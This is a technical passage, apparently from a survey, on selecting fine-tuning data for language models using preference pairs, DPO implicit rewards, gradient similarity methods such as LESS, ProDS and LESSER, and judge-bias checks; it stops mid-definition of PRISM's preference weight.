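The same researchers got better labels by using the model to predict the user's reaction. They measured how likely the model was to continue the conversation with replies such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!", then subtracted the average for negative replies from the average for positive ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 56% to 66%. The method takes 60 short calculations per response, one for each reply on their list, and someone has to write a list that suits the task.

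PRISM starts with pairs that are already labeled and uses the model's relative likelihood for the better response only to set how much weight each pair receives.

### Labels from the implicit reward

Pairs can also be labelled using the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO, which is β times the increase in a response's log-likelihood over the reference model. Suppose a short response has a log-likelihood of −40 under the trained model and −42 under the reference, while a longer one has −60 and −68. The short response has the higher likelihood under the trained model, but the long one has the higher implicit reward because training raised its log-likelihood by 8, compared with 2 for the short one. With β at 0.1, the rewards are 0.2 for the short response and 0.8 for the long one, so the model's implied probability that the long response is better is σ(0.6), or about 65%.

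*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) applies this idea in a method called DICE. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected responses. On 500 pairs, these labels agreed with GPT-4o's 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed 62.4% of the time, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. The margin of error is about four points, so DICE's lead over the second reward model is uncertain.

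Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, start with only 2,000 labelled pairs. They train a model on these with DPO, have it write two responses to each new prompt, and use its output probabilities to label which one is better. They use the same implicit reward formula as DICE, but their reference is always the original SFT model, while DICE updates the reference after each round.

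They also compared several sources of labels by training the same model for one more round. Before that round, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Source of the labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, original SFT model as reference | 15.1% | 19.6% |
| Implicit reward, previous round's model as reference | 13.7% | 17.7% |
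| PairRM, an outside reward model | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Likelihood alone, no reference model | 12.8% | 12.4% |

Likelihood alone did worst, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures. The fixed reference did best, perhaps because it captures everything the model has learned from preferences, not just what it learned in the latest round.

### The limits of self-labelling

When the implicit reward supplies the label, the chosen response is the one the model has already moved towards, so the pairs cannot correct the model's ranking errors. If DPO has trained the model to favour confident mistakes, those mistakes will be labelled as better, and selection will favour examples that reinforce them.

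The DICE training results show signs of this problem. Two rounds raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 20.7%, but a third lowered it to 14.0%. A second model's rate rose from 18.2% to 27.6% and then fell to 20.6%. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on its own labels may keep reinforcing its current beliefs. Mixing in some of the original preference pairs helped, though the best share was half for one model and a tenth for the other.

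Kim and colleagues weaken the labels of the 10% of pairs the model is least confident about. This and a related refinement raised their final win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%. But this method misses pairs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. In a separate test, their model improved on most kinds of task, though it barely improved at coding and became worse at mathematics, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong.

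The 2,000 starting labels come from UltraFeedback and so from GPT-4, although the paper describes them as human. A GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend GPT-4's preferences from a few pairs to many, but not that it can do the same for human preferences.

Self-labelling saves very little in data selection. These methods were designed for tens of thousands of training pairs, and Kim and colleagues needed one to two hours on four graphics processors to label 10,000. A strong outside judge could label a target set of 36 pairs cheaply, or a person could do it in an afternoon. Self-labelling makes more sense when the developer can't send the data to an outside service or needs far more pairs.

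### How labelling errors affect the direction

If a judge mislabels a random fraction e of the pairs, each wrong label reverses that pair's preference direction. The average direction is still correct on average, but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At 70% accuracy, e is 0.3, so five or six of 18 pairs would be wrong and only 40% of the signal would remain, while the noise from individual pairs would stay about the same. Because averaging reduces noise with the square root of the number of pairs, making up for the loss takes about six times as many pairs (1/0.4²).

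Systematic errors are more serious because they don't average out. If a judge consistently favours longer answers, every additional pair makes the length component of the direction clearer.

Judges do make such errors. Zhang and colleagues tested six judge models on two sets of chat pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. On the easy set, all six chose the preferred response more than 80% of the time. On the hard set, four did worse than guessing. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 43%, and the weakest judge scored 38%. With 456 pairs, scores that low are unlikely to be bad luck, so these judges must have favored something about the worse responses. The best of the six, trained on about a million labelled pairs, scored 77%. These judges are now old and stronger ones should do better, but high accuracy on easy pairs doesn't guarantee even chance-level accuracy on hard ones.

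### Checking for length, position and style

Length is the easiest bias to measure. Kim and colleagues' model won 21.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, but only 15.4% after the correction for length, so by that estimate more than a quarter of its wins depended on longer answers. After two rounds, its responses had grown from about 900 characters to more than 2,700.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to length from each response's reward before labelling. DICE sets the penalty so that chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths. When the researchers trained a model only on its own pairs, adding this penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9% and shortened the average answer from 2,570 to 2,109 characters. Doubling the penalty reduced the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

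A developer should compare the lengths of the better and worse responses in the pairs before applying any length penalty, because a judge can be biased towards longer or shorter responses. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured slightly shorter answers on WizardLM. Some differences in length are not bias, since some questions deserve longer answers. Reading the pairs in which the judge chose a much longer or much shorter response will usually show whether the preference was justified.

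To detect whether the judge favors the first or second position, the developer can show it each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Guo and colleagues do this in their final evaluation. A response wins overall if it wins at least one of the two comparisons and loses neither, and one win each counts as a tie. Between 36% and 40% of the comparisons in their test of the three combinations ended in ties. These ties include both pairs that GPT-4 scored equally and pairs on which its verdict changed with the order. When building a target set, it is better to count the two separately, because equal scores suggest that the responses are equally good, while frequent reversals suggest that the judge is unreliable.

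A judge's preference for its own style is harder to detect than position bias, because swapping the order of the responses doesn't reveal it. A second judge from another developer can help, especially if the first will also evaluate the fine-tuned model. The two judges can still agree on the worse response, since both may have learned the same preferences from similar data.

The most direct way to check the judge is to label some pairs by hand without seeing its verdicts. If a person labels 50 pairs and the judge agrees on 40, its true rate of agreement with that person is probably between about 69% and 91%. A sample of this size can reveal a poor judge but is too small to choose between two good ones. Target sets like those in ProDS are small enough that the developer can label every pair and use the judge as a second opinion.

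## Scoring and ranking the pool at an affordable cost

Once the target pairs have labels, the developer has to score every candidate against them. Nearly all the computation goes into processing the candidates, since a pool may hold 270,000 examples and a target set only a few dozen pairs. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this computation. One is to score the pool with a smaller model, which Guo and colleagues tested using preference pairs as the target set. Tests of the other methods used reference answers or no target set.

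### The procedure in ProDS

ProDS keeps most of the LESS procedure and adds a round of preference training:

1. Run the SFT warm-up: fine-tune the base model for four passes on a random 5% of the pool. This brings its gradients closer to the ones it will have during the real training run.
2. Run the DPO warm-up: train the result for one pass on preference pairs equal in number to 5% of the pool, with a frozen copy as the reference model. Until the two copies differ, every pair has the same weight of one half.
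3. Compute one gradient per candidate, using the SFT loss on its stored response. It describes how a training step on that example would move the model.
4. Project each gradient down to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, and store the result.
5. Compute one gradient per target pair, using the DPO loss, and project it with the same matrix so that it remains comparable with the candidates' gradients.
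6. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each target pair, and combine the results into one score per candidate.
7. Sort the candidates by score and keep the top 5% or 10% for fine-tuning.

ProDS builds on the LESS framework, which computes gradients only for the parameters that low-rank adapters (LoRA) add. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, the thin matrices could be 4,096 by 128 and 128 by 4,096, with about 1 million entries in total. In Llama-2-7B, using only the LoRA parameters cuts each gradient from 6.7 billion numbers to 134 million.

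Random projection shrinks each gradient further, from 134 million entries to 8,192 numbers. Each number is a sum of all the entries with random signs. In the dot product of two projected gradients, the unwanted cross terms cancel on average, leaving a value proportional to the original dot product. The cancellation is imperfect, so each cosine has a typical error of about 1/√8,192, or 0.011. This error can reorder candidates near the cut-off but hardly affects those far above it. With 1,024 numbers, the error would be 0.031. Xia and colleagues tried sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 and found that all beat random selection, with better results at larger sizes.

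ProDS computes the candidates' gradients on the model after the SFT warm-up and the pairs' gradients on the model after the DPO warm-up. The one-step estimate strictly requires both to be computed at the same parameters. One short round of DPO probably doesn't move the model far, but Guo and colleagues don't measure the effect of the mismatch or report an ablation without the DPO warm-up.

### Storage and computing time

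Each projected gradient has 8,192 numbers, so the gradients of 270,000 candidates at one checkpoint contain about 2.2 billion numbers. They take up 4.4 GB at two bytes per number, or 8.8 GB at four. LESS stores gradients from four checkpoints, and Xia and colleagues report a total of 17.7 GB, which matches two bytes per number. Without the projection, the LoRA gradients would need about 72 TB per checkpoint. The projected gradients of 36 target pairs take up 0.6 MB per checkpoint.

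On this pool, the two ProDS warm-ups took 3.5 hours on four graphics processors, and computing the gradients took 20 hours on one faster processor. These times exclude generating at least 13,500 responses for the DPO warm-up and making at least 13,500 GPT-4 calls to check them. LESS took 48 processor-hours to compute gradients at four checkpoints. Comparing the stored gradients with a target set took less than a minute, so a developer with several target tasks can reuse them with almost no extra computing time.

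The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer checkpoints. With one checkpoint, LESS averaged 47.8 on its three benchmarks, compared with 49.3 with four and 46.0 for random selection, so it kept a little over half of the gain. Larger warm-ups helped only slightly, raising the average to 49.9 with 25% of the pool and 50.5 with the whole pool. An existing chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was not a good substitute for the warm-up, since its gradients gave an average of 46.2, no better than the base model's.

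### Cosine similarity, length and gradient size

A dot product can be high because a candidate's gradient is large or because it is well aligned with the target. Suppose a short candidate has a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.2 with the target, while a long candidate has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. If the target gradient has length 1, the dot products are 1.0 and 0.6, so the short candidate ranks first even though it is less aligned with the target, whereas cosine similarity ranks the long candidate first.

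Guo and colleagues compared cosine similarity with the dot product in ProDS, using Llama-3.2-1B and the WizardLM test. Cosine similarity gave a winning score of 1.06 and the dot product 0.99. With 218 prompts, the gap is about the size of its standard error, so this is weak support for cosine. An argument for the dot product is that it takes gradient size into account. A candidate that the model has already learned has a tiny gradient, so training on it changes almost nothing, but its cosine similarity can still be high.

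The choice between averaging and summing the loss over tokens matters mainly when candidates are scored with dot products, where averaging favours short candidates and summing favours long ones. If the token gradients were independent and of equal size, a 400-token response would have a summed gradient twice as large as a 100-token response, but an averaged gradient half as large. With cosine similarity the two give the same score, because dividing a vector by a constant doesn't change its direction.

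The choice between summing and averaging still matters for the target pairs, where a difference in length between the two responses changes the preference direction. PRISM avoids this by averaging, but the DPO loss sums log-likelihoods, so length still affects the target gradients in ProDS even though step 6 uses cosines.

### Correcting for curvature

Influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss surface, which the plain gradient comparison ignores. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the same data, with reference answers as the target. They approximated the Hessian layer by layer using products of much smaller matrices.

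With Llama-3.2-3B scoring its own data, the average over MMLU, BBH and TyDi QA was 49.05 with plain gradients and 48.87 with the correction. With Gemma-3-4B, the correction raised the average from 45.16 to 47.17, mostly because of TyDi QA. The correction helped with seven of the ten scoring models, and the average gain across all ten was 0.4 points. The results include no measure of variation between runs, and a gain that small could easily be noise. Plain gradients are a reasonable default until someone tests the correction on preference pairs.

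### One ranking or a turn for each prompt

A candidate has a separate similarity to each target, and the rule for combining these similarities determines which targets the selection serves. LESS gives each candidate its best score on any part of the task and ranks the whole pool in one list. ProDS takes a weighted sum over the target pairs, which favours candidates that suit many of them. LESSER cycles through the target prompts in round-robin order, selecting the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each.

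Suppose prompt A's three best candidates have cosines of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and prompt B's have 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Taking the top three from a single ranked list would select only A's candidates. Alternating between the prompts, starting with A, would select two of A's and one of B's. B's low cosines may mean that its gradient is noisy or that the pool contains little that would help with it, but they don't mean that B matters less to the developer.

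Preference labels need more careful checking under the round-robin rule than when scores are summed over all pairs. If 36 pairs share 5,200 places, each gets about 144. A pair with the wrong label would then fill its places with examples that favour the worse response, whereas a sum would dilute the error. LESSER applies the same rule to every method it compares, so its results don't show which rule works better.

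### Scoring with a smaller model

A 1-billion-parameter model needs far less computation per gradient than a 7-billion-parameter model. Guo and colleagues tested whether data selected using one model is also useful for fine-tuning another. In each case, they fine-tuned the second model on the top 10% of Alpaca, as ranked using the first, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on all of Alpaca, evaluating both on WizardLM.

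| Model that scored the data | Model fine-tuned on it | Wins, ties, losses | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | 74, 84, 60 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-2-7B | 92, 62, 64 | 1.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | 89, 70, 59 | 1.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B | 89, 67, 62 | 1.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 78, 68, 72 | 1.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-7B | 78, 67, 73 | 1.02 |

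Llama-2-7B did about as well when trained on data selected using the small model as on data selected using Llama-2-7B itself, and Guo and colleagues conclude that small models can be used to select data. Their benchmark results are much less encouraging. The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on 5% of the 270,000-example pool, with Xia and colleagues' figures for random selection.

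| Task | Random | LESS, chosen by 1B | LESS, chosen by 7B | ProDS, chosen by 1B | ProDS, chosen by 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 45.2 | 50.8 |
| TyDi QA | 52.7 | 49.7 | 56.2 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 43.1 |

With the small model, ProDS lost 5.6 points on MMLU and 5.9 on TyDi QA and fell below random selection on both. The small model's choices held up only on BBH. LESS shows a similar pattern, so the preference pairs probably aren't the cause. Some of the difference from WizardLM may arise because Alpaca is fairly uniform, while the larger pool mixes very different formats, so a poor choice there does more harm.

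Small size alone doesn't explain the failure either. Xia and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 14 million parameters could choose useful data for much larger Pythia models, even though it couldn't solve the tasks itself. They also used Llama-2-7B to choose data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Training on this data beat random selection in all six comparisons and scored at most 1.2 points below training on data the target model chose itself. Their derivation suggests that transfer works when the same examples have similar gradients in both models. This may be less true of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, which come from different generations.

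Results from models of the same generation partly fit this. When Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B to choose data for Llama-3.2-3B, the larger model scored about half a point lower or less on MMLU and BBH than it did with data it chose itself, but 4.3 points lower on TyDi QA. A developer should therefore compare a small model's selection with a random one on the actual task before relying on it.

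### Proxies compressed from the target model

Chen and colleagues' own method, Iprox, builds the small scoring model from the large one by replacing each large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The standard way to do this, singular value decomposition, chooses the thinner matrices whose product best reproduces the original weights. In a test on a small network, this approach preserved the network's loss fairly well, but the ranking of influential examples deteriorated much faster.

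Iprox therefore rescales each matrix before compressing it, giving more importance to directions where the layer's inputs are usually large and where the loss is most sensitive. It then briefly trains the compressed model to reproduce the original's gradients and output probabilities. The two stages together use 1% of the pool. The table shows the average score on the three benchmarks for each model used to select the data, along with that model's number of parameters in billions.

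| Target model | Target itself | Smaller released model | Smallest Iprox proxy | Largest Iprox proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1) | 47.54 (1.3) | 48.97 (2.5) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1) | 45.65 (1.6) | 47.06 (3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7) | 64.18 (1.5) | 65.32 (3.1) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5) | 60.43 (3.3) | 61.62 (5.8) |

On Llama-3.2-3B, scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model, 40 with the released 1-billion-parameter model, and 43 to 51 with Iprox, including the time to build the proxy. The largest proxy kept almost all of the full model's score, while the smallest beat the released small model by only 0.2 points. In three of the four families, the largest proxy beat the full model it approximated. Either run-to-run noise is larger than these gaps, or the full model's gradients aren't the best guide.

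All of these tests used reference answers. A compressed model is less certain to preserve a preference direction, which is the small difference between two similar gradients. An error that barely affects either gradient could change that difference considerably.

### Gradients from the output layer alone

LESSER, released in October 2026, avoids most of the gradient computation. A model's last layer multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

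(p − e) hᵀ

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If a three-token vocabulary has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first token is correct, the error p − e is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The gradient of a whole response is the sum over its tokens.

The model produces both p and h during the forward pass, when it reads the text. A full gradient also needs a backward pass, which traces the error back through every layer. The dot product of two single-token gradients equals the dot product of their errors multiplied by the dot product of their internal vectors, so it is large when the model makes similar mistakes in similar contexts. LESSER projects the errors to 64 numbers and the internal vectors to 128, which again gives 8,192 numbers per example.

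From timings on 10,000 examples, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full pool of 197,196 would take 3.2 processor-hours with LESSER and 56.2 with LESS. Much of this 17.8-fold speedup comes from LESSER using one model where LESS uses four checkpoints. LESSER is still 4.4 times faster than LESS with a single checkpoint, and it needs no warm-up.

The comparison covered four models, five tasks and three selection sizes. LESSER and LESS differed by an average of 1.3 points in either direction, but over all 60 comparisons LESSER averaged only about 0.2 points lower. LESSER's losses were largest on TyDi QA with few examples. With 1,000 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 50.2 with LESSER, 54.6 with LESS and 49.4 with random selection. With 10,000 examples, the gap between LESSER and LESS shrank to 0.8 points. On code generation with the same model, LESSER scored about 4 points higher than LESS at every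 selection size.

LESS and LESSER reach similar scores with almost entirely different data. When each selected 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, only about 360 appeared in both sets. To see why the scores were still similar, Zhang and colleagues compared the average full gradients of training batches, after subtracting the average for random batches. The cosine similarity was 0.29 between LESS and LESSER batches, 0.53 between two batches from the same LESS selection, and about zero for random batches. This suggests that the two selections move the model in substantially similar overall directions during training.

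The same formula could also be used for preference pairs. Adding the output-layer gradients of the chosen response and subtracting those of the rejected one gives a preference direction for that layer without a backward pass. Zhang and colleagues used positive and negative weights to choose problems for reinforcement learning, but their SFT tests used only reference answers.

### Predicting which examples will help

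Another way to reduce computation is to measure the effect of a few examples and train a small predictor to estimate the effect of the rest. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) does this for models that process images and text. Despite its name, it compares training examples with one another and doesn't use chosen and rejected responses.

The method first picks a varied 5% of the pool. In each of 16 rounds, it draws 1,024 of these examples, records the model's loss on each, takes one training step on the whole batch, records the losses again and then discards the step. One example counts as preferred over another if its loss fell by a larger proportion. A small network learns to predict these preferences from a numerical summary of each example's text and image, and then scores the whole pool. To make the final selection, the method adds together this score, a quality rating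 from another model and a measure of how much the example differs from those already selected.

On Vision-Flan, a set of about 186,000 examples, a model trained on the selected 10% averaged 102.6% of the performance of one trained on all the data, compared with 95.3% for a random 10%. Selecting with the predictor alone gave 92.3%, worse than random selection. Sun and colleagues think this is because the predictor picks mostly from a narrow range of easy examples. Selecting by quality and variety without the predictor gave 100.2%, so adding the predictor to those two measures raised the average by about 2.4 points.

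The method doesn't save much computation either. On another dataset it took 19 processor-hours, the most of the eight methods they timed. Their results also complicate the case for a warm-up. When they ran the test steps on a model already fine-tuned on 5% of the data, performance at the 5% budget fell from 100.8% to 93.2%. But their method measures how fast the model learns an example, while LESS measures how well the example's gradient matches a target, so a warm-up may suit LESS but not this method.

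Data-DPO has no target set, so we can't tell from it how well a predictor would reproduce targeted scores. Chen and colleagues tested such a predictor, using reference answers. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 45.7 when fine-tuned on data chosen by a small model trained to predict influence scores, and 47.4 when fine-tuned on data chosen using the gradients of Llama-3.2-1B.

### Scores from the loss before and after training

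Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *DavIR*, score examples using no gradients at all. They train the base model on the whole pool, measure each example's loss under the model before and after, and compute

score = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

The numerator is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. Dividing by the initial loss reduces the influence of length. If one example's loss falls from 100 to 80 and another's from 40 to 28, the first has the larger drop, but the second scores higher, at 0.3 against 0.2. On Alpaca with Gemma-2B, the division lowered the rank correlation between score and length from 0.75 to 0.30, but on a set of programming problems it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.62.

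Trained on 6,000 Alpaca examples chosen this way, Gemma-2B won 20.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 18.3% when trained on all 52,000 examples and 16.1% when trained on a random 6,000. Choosing examples with an influence-function method gave 18.6%. But for grade-school mathematics, selection gave no clear gain over using all the data. The scores also transferred poorly between models: LLaMA-7B had a winning score of 1.125 with data it had scored itself, but only 0.825 with data scored by LLaMA-13B.

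Each DavIR score takes only two forward passes, but the developer must first train on the entire pool. DavIR therefore saves computation only if the developer plans to train on the smaller set many times. It uses no target set or preference pairs, so it selects data the model learns easily rather than data for a particular task.

Replacing the full training run with one small step along the average preference direction would connect this method to the preference score. Each candidate's log-likelihood would then change roughly in proportion to its dot product with that direction. This would give the same ranking as the gradient pipeline with dot products, without storing gradients or running a backward pass for the candidates. However, the length bias of dot products would return, and every new target would require another pass over the pool. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues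 tested this version.

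## Combining and weighting the chosen and rejected signals

Scoring gives each candidate a separate similarity to every target pair, and these similarities must be combined into one number to rank the candidates. ProDS splits the pairs into two groups and balances the groups differently for each candidate. PRISM keeps the pairs in one group and gives more weight to those where the model already prefers the better response.

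### The two directions in ProDS

ProDS groups the target pairs by which of its two model copies gave the better answer according to GPT-4, but it always labels the second copy's answer as the winner. This label is correct in the approach group, where GPT-4 chose the second copy's answer. In the avoid group, GPT-4 chose the first copy's answer, so the label is deliberately wrong and the pair's DPO gradient describes a move from the better answer to the worse one.

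Within each group, ProDS adds up the candidate's cosine similarities to the pairs, weighting each by the length of that pair's gradient. Call the two sums the improving score and the worsening score. The final score is

score = Λ × improving − (1 − Λ) × worsening

where Λ is a number that ProDS sets separately for each candidate. A candidate with an improving score of 0.30, a worsening score of −0.10 and a Λ of 0.7 gets 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24.

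Guo and colleagues tested the parts of this rule with the same model and 218 WizardLM prompts as in their test of the model copies. A score of 1 again means parity with training on all of Alpaca. The standard errors below follow from the published counts. For n prompts and a winning score w,

standard error = √( ( (wins + losses)/n − (w − 1)² ) / n )

| Variant | Wins, ties, losses | Winning score | Standard error |
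|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 52, 61, 105 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| One merged set of correctly labelled pairs | 54, 72, 92 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Fixed subtraction, improving − worsening | 61, 82, 75 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Equal weight for every pair in a group | 66, 75, 77 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dot product instead of cosine | 81, 54, 83 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Full method | 74, 84, 60 | 1.06 | 0.05 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the avoid group matters, because a merged set shows only the direction to approach. They also conclude that optimising Λ matters more than the other details of the calculation.

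The counts support the full method's advantage over the merged set more strongly than its advantage over fixed subtraction. If two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 0.075 here. The full method beats the merged set by 0.24, a little over three standard errors. It beats fixed subtraction by 0.13, or 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two.

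A paired comparison would be more sensitive, because all the models answered the same prompts. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), pairing the results on 164 programming problems reduces the standard error of a difference from 6 points to 4. A similar reduction here would put the gap of 0.13 at about two and a half standard errors. But pairing requires the result for each prompt, and the paper gives only totals.

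The random seed used in training is another source of variation in a model's results, according to Wang. A different seed can shift many answers at once, and the spread across prompts in one run won't fully show that. Each row of the table appears to come from one training run.

### Reversing a pair reverses its gradient

The explanation for the avoid group has a more basic problem. For a correctly labelled pair with implicit reward margin m, the gradient of the DPO loss is

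−β (1 − σ(m)) (g_chosen − g_rejected)

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the margin and of the difference in brackets. Since 1 − σ(−m) equals σ(m), the gradient of the reversed pair is

+β σ(m) (g_chosen − g_rejected)

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a candidate with a cosine of 0.2 to the correct pair has a cosine of −0.2 to the reversed one, and subtracting the reversed pair's score adds 0.2.

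The avoid group therefore doesn't tell ProDS about anything that correctly labelled pairs would miss. A correctly labelled pair already contains what to avoid, because its gradient includes g_rejected with a minus sign. If S₁ is the improving score and S₂ is the worsening score with its sign changed, the ProDS score becomes

score = Λ S₁ + (1 − Λ) S₂

S₁ and S₂ both measure how far a candidate would move the model towards better answers, but S₁ covers the prompts where the second copy answered better, and S₂ covers those where the first copy did. In the version that scored 1.06, the first copy had trained on all of Alpaca and the second on a random 10%, so this division of the prompts has no obvious connection to what the final model should learn.

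Apart from Λ, the merged and separate versions can differ only in how they weight the pairs. ProDS weights each pair by the length of its gradient, and reversing the label makes the gradient eᵐ times as long, where m is the pair's margin. The two weights are therefore equal at a margin of zero. If the DPO warm-up has raised the margin to 0.2, the weight is 0.45 with the correct label and 0.55 with the reversed one. Pairs in the smaller group would also count for more if ProDS divided each group's sum by its total weight, but the paper describes a plain weighted sum.

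With small margins, then, fixed subtraction and the merged set should rank the candidates almost identically, but their winning scores were 0.94 and 0.83. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it, and it is nearly as large as the gap between fixed subtraction and the full method.

Pure luck is less likely given other results: the full method scored at least 1.03 with each of the three choices of model copies, higher than every simplified variant in the table. However, all these tests share the same prompts. Something in the full method may help, but the benefit can't come from a new direction.

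### How ProDS sets Λ

ProDS sets Λ by simulated annealing, which starts from random values and repeatedly tries small random changes. It keeps every change that lowers a quantity called the energy, and some that raise it, with a probability that shrinks as a parameter called the temperature falls. Keeping some changes that raise the energy can help a search escape a poor solution that no small change would improve.

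In ProDS the energy is minus the sum of all the candidates' scores, so the search looks for the values of Λ that make the total score as high as possible. This problem doesn't need a search. Each Λ affects only one candidate's score, and that score is a straight line in Λ:

S₂ + Λ (S₁ − S₂)

On the range from 0 to 1, a straight line reaches its highest point at one end. The best Λ is 1 if S₁ is larger than S₂ and 0 if it is smaller, so the optimal score is simply the larger of the two:

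best score = max(improving, −worsening)

The choice of Λ can greatly change the ranking. The next table compares four invented candidates under three rules. The random values of Λ for the four candidates are, in order, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Candidate | Improving | Worsening | Λ = ½ | Best Λ | Random Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
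| C | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Setting every Λ to one half gives the same ranking as fixed subtraction, with candidate D last. D would move the model towards better answers on one group of prompts and towards worse answers on the other. At the optimum, D gets a Λ of 1 and overtakes B, because that value removes the penalty for the kind of candidate that the avoid group is meant to screen out. Guo and colleagues describe the energy function as penalising similarity to the worsening direction, but it can't do so when the optimisation can set the penalty's weight to zero.

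The search as printed probably ends far from this optimum. The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 5% per step until it drops below 0.01, which takes 90 steps. Each step adds a random number to the Λ of every one of Alpaca's 52,002 examples, then accepts or rejects all the changes together. In an accepted step, only slightly more than half of the values move in the right direction, about 50.1% if all the candidates matter equally.

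Let s be the typical size of one random change. Even if the search accepted only improvements, 90 steps would move a typical Λ about 0.16 s towards its best value, while the random part of the accepted changes would scatter it by almost 7 s. With s at 0.01, those distances are 0.0016 and 0.07. The starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so on average they are 0.5 from the best value. Larger changes don't solve the problem, because moving a typical Λ by 0.5 would need an s of about 3, which would scatter it by about 20, far outside the range from 0 to 1.

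If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the random starting values largely determined Λ. The full method would then amount to fixed subtraction with random noise added to the ranking, and the noise would be largest for candidates whose S₁ and S₂ differ most. It is hard to see why this would raise the winning score by 0.13. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the size of the random changes, a rule for keeping Λ between 0 and 1, or results from repeated runs. The actual code may have run more steps or tested each Λ separately, which would bring the result closer to the maximum.

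A developer can avoid the uncertainty by computing the maximum directly, which takes one comparison per candidate. But the maximum favours candidates that do well on either group, and there is little reason to want that when the groups depend on which copy of the model happened to answer better. LESS also takes a maximum, but over meaningful parts of a task, such as languages. The merged set is the simpler starting point, and the ProDS experiment that gave it a low score should be repeated with several training runs before anyone relies on the result.

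### Measuring harm on separate prompts

A second signal adds information when it comes from different prompts or a different behaviour. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects data that improves a target task while limiting changes to the model's behaviour on separate reference prompts, which might cover safety or general knowledge that the developer wants to preserve.

They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's probabilities on the reference prompts before and after an update. For a small movement Δ of the parameters, the drift is approximately

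½ Δᵀ F Δ

The matrix F is the Fisher information, which describes how strongly a movement in each direction changes the model's responses to the reference prompts. The method looks for the step that lowers the target loss most while keeping both the drift and the size of the step within fixed limits. When both limits bind, the best step is proportional to

−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the target loss, I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number that depends on the two limits.

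Suppose the target task alone favours a step in direction (3, 1), and the reference prompts are sensitive only to the first parameter, with a Fisher value of 8. With α at 1, the method divides the first component by 9 and the second by 1, which gives (0.33, 1). The step now mainly changes the second parameter, which doesn't affect the reference behaviour. Adding reversed target pairs couldn't turn the step in this way, because their gradients lie along the same lines as those of the correct pairs.

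For small steps, a drift limit of ρ lets the probability of any given set of bad responses to the reference prompts rise by at most about √(ρ/2) on average. For example, a ρ of 0.02 allows a rise of up to about 10 percentage points. With no drift limit, the step follows the target gradient, as in LESS.

Jung and colleagues then build the training set greedily, adding examples whose combined effect approximates the desired step. They tested the method on coding, medical questions, emotional support and instruction following, and report less drift with competitive results on the target tasks. Their target gradient comes from ordinary training examples, but a preference direction could replace it in the formula.

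### PRISM's preference weight

PRISM uses correctly labelled pairs throughout and decides how much each should count. It starts with the probability of a response raised to the power 1/length, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Call this p̄. The preference weight of a pair is

π = p̄_chosen / (p̄_chosen + p̄_rejected)

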